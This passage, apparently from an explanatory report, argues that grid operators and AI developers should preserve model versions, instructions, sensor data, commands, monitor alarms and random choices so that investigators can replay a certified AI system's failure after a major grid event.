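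The Iberian panel wants grid companies to practise delivering standardised data within 24 hours of a major event. If a certified AI system failed and its deployer heard about it three months later, much of the evidence could be gone. A sensor might have been replaced, the logs deleted and the system updated several times. Every other site using the same world model would also have kept relying on it for those three months.

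The developer and the deployer should therefore agree in advance to preserve the exact version of the AI system and its world model, the system's instructions and tools, the sensor readings, the commands it sent and the alarms from the runtime monitor. Investigators could then give the system the same inputs again, much as the manufacturers fed the recorded wave into their inverters. Many AI systems choose their outputs partly at random, so the record must also include those random choices, or the second run may differ from the one that caused the harm.
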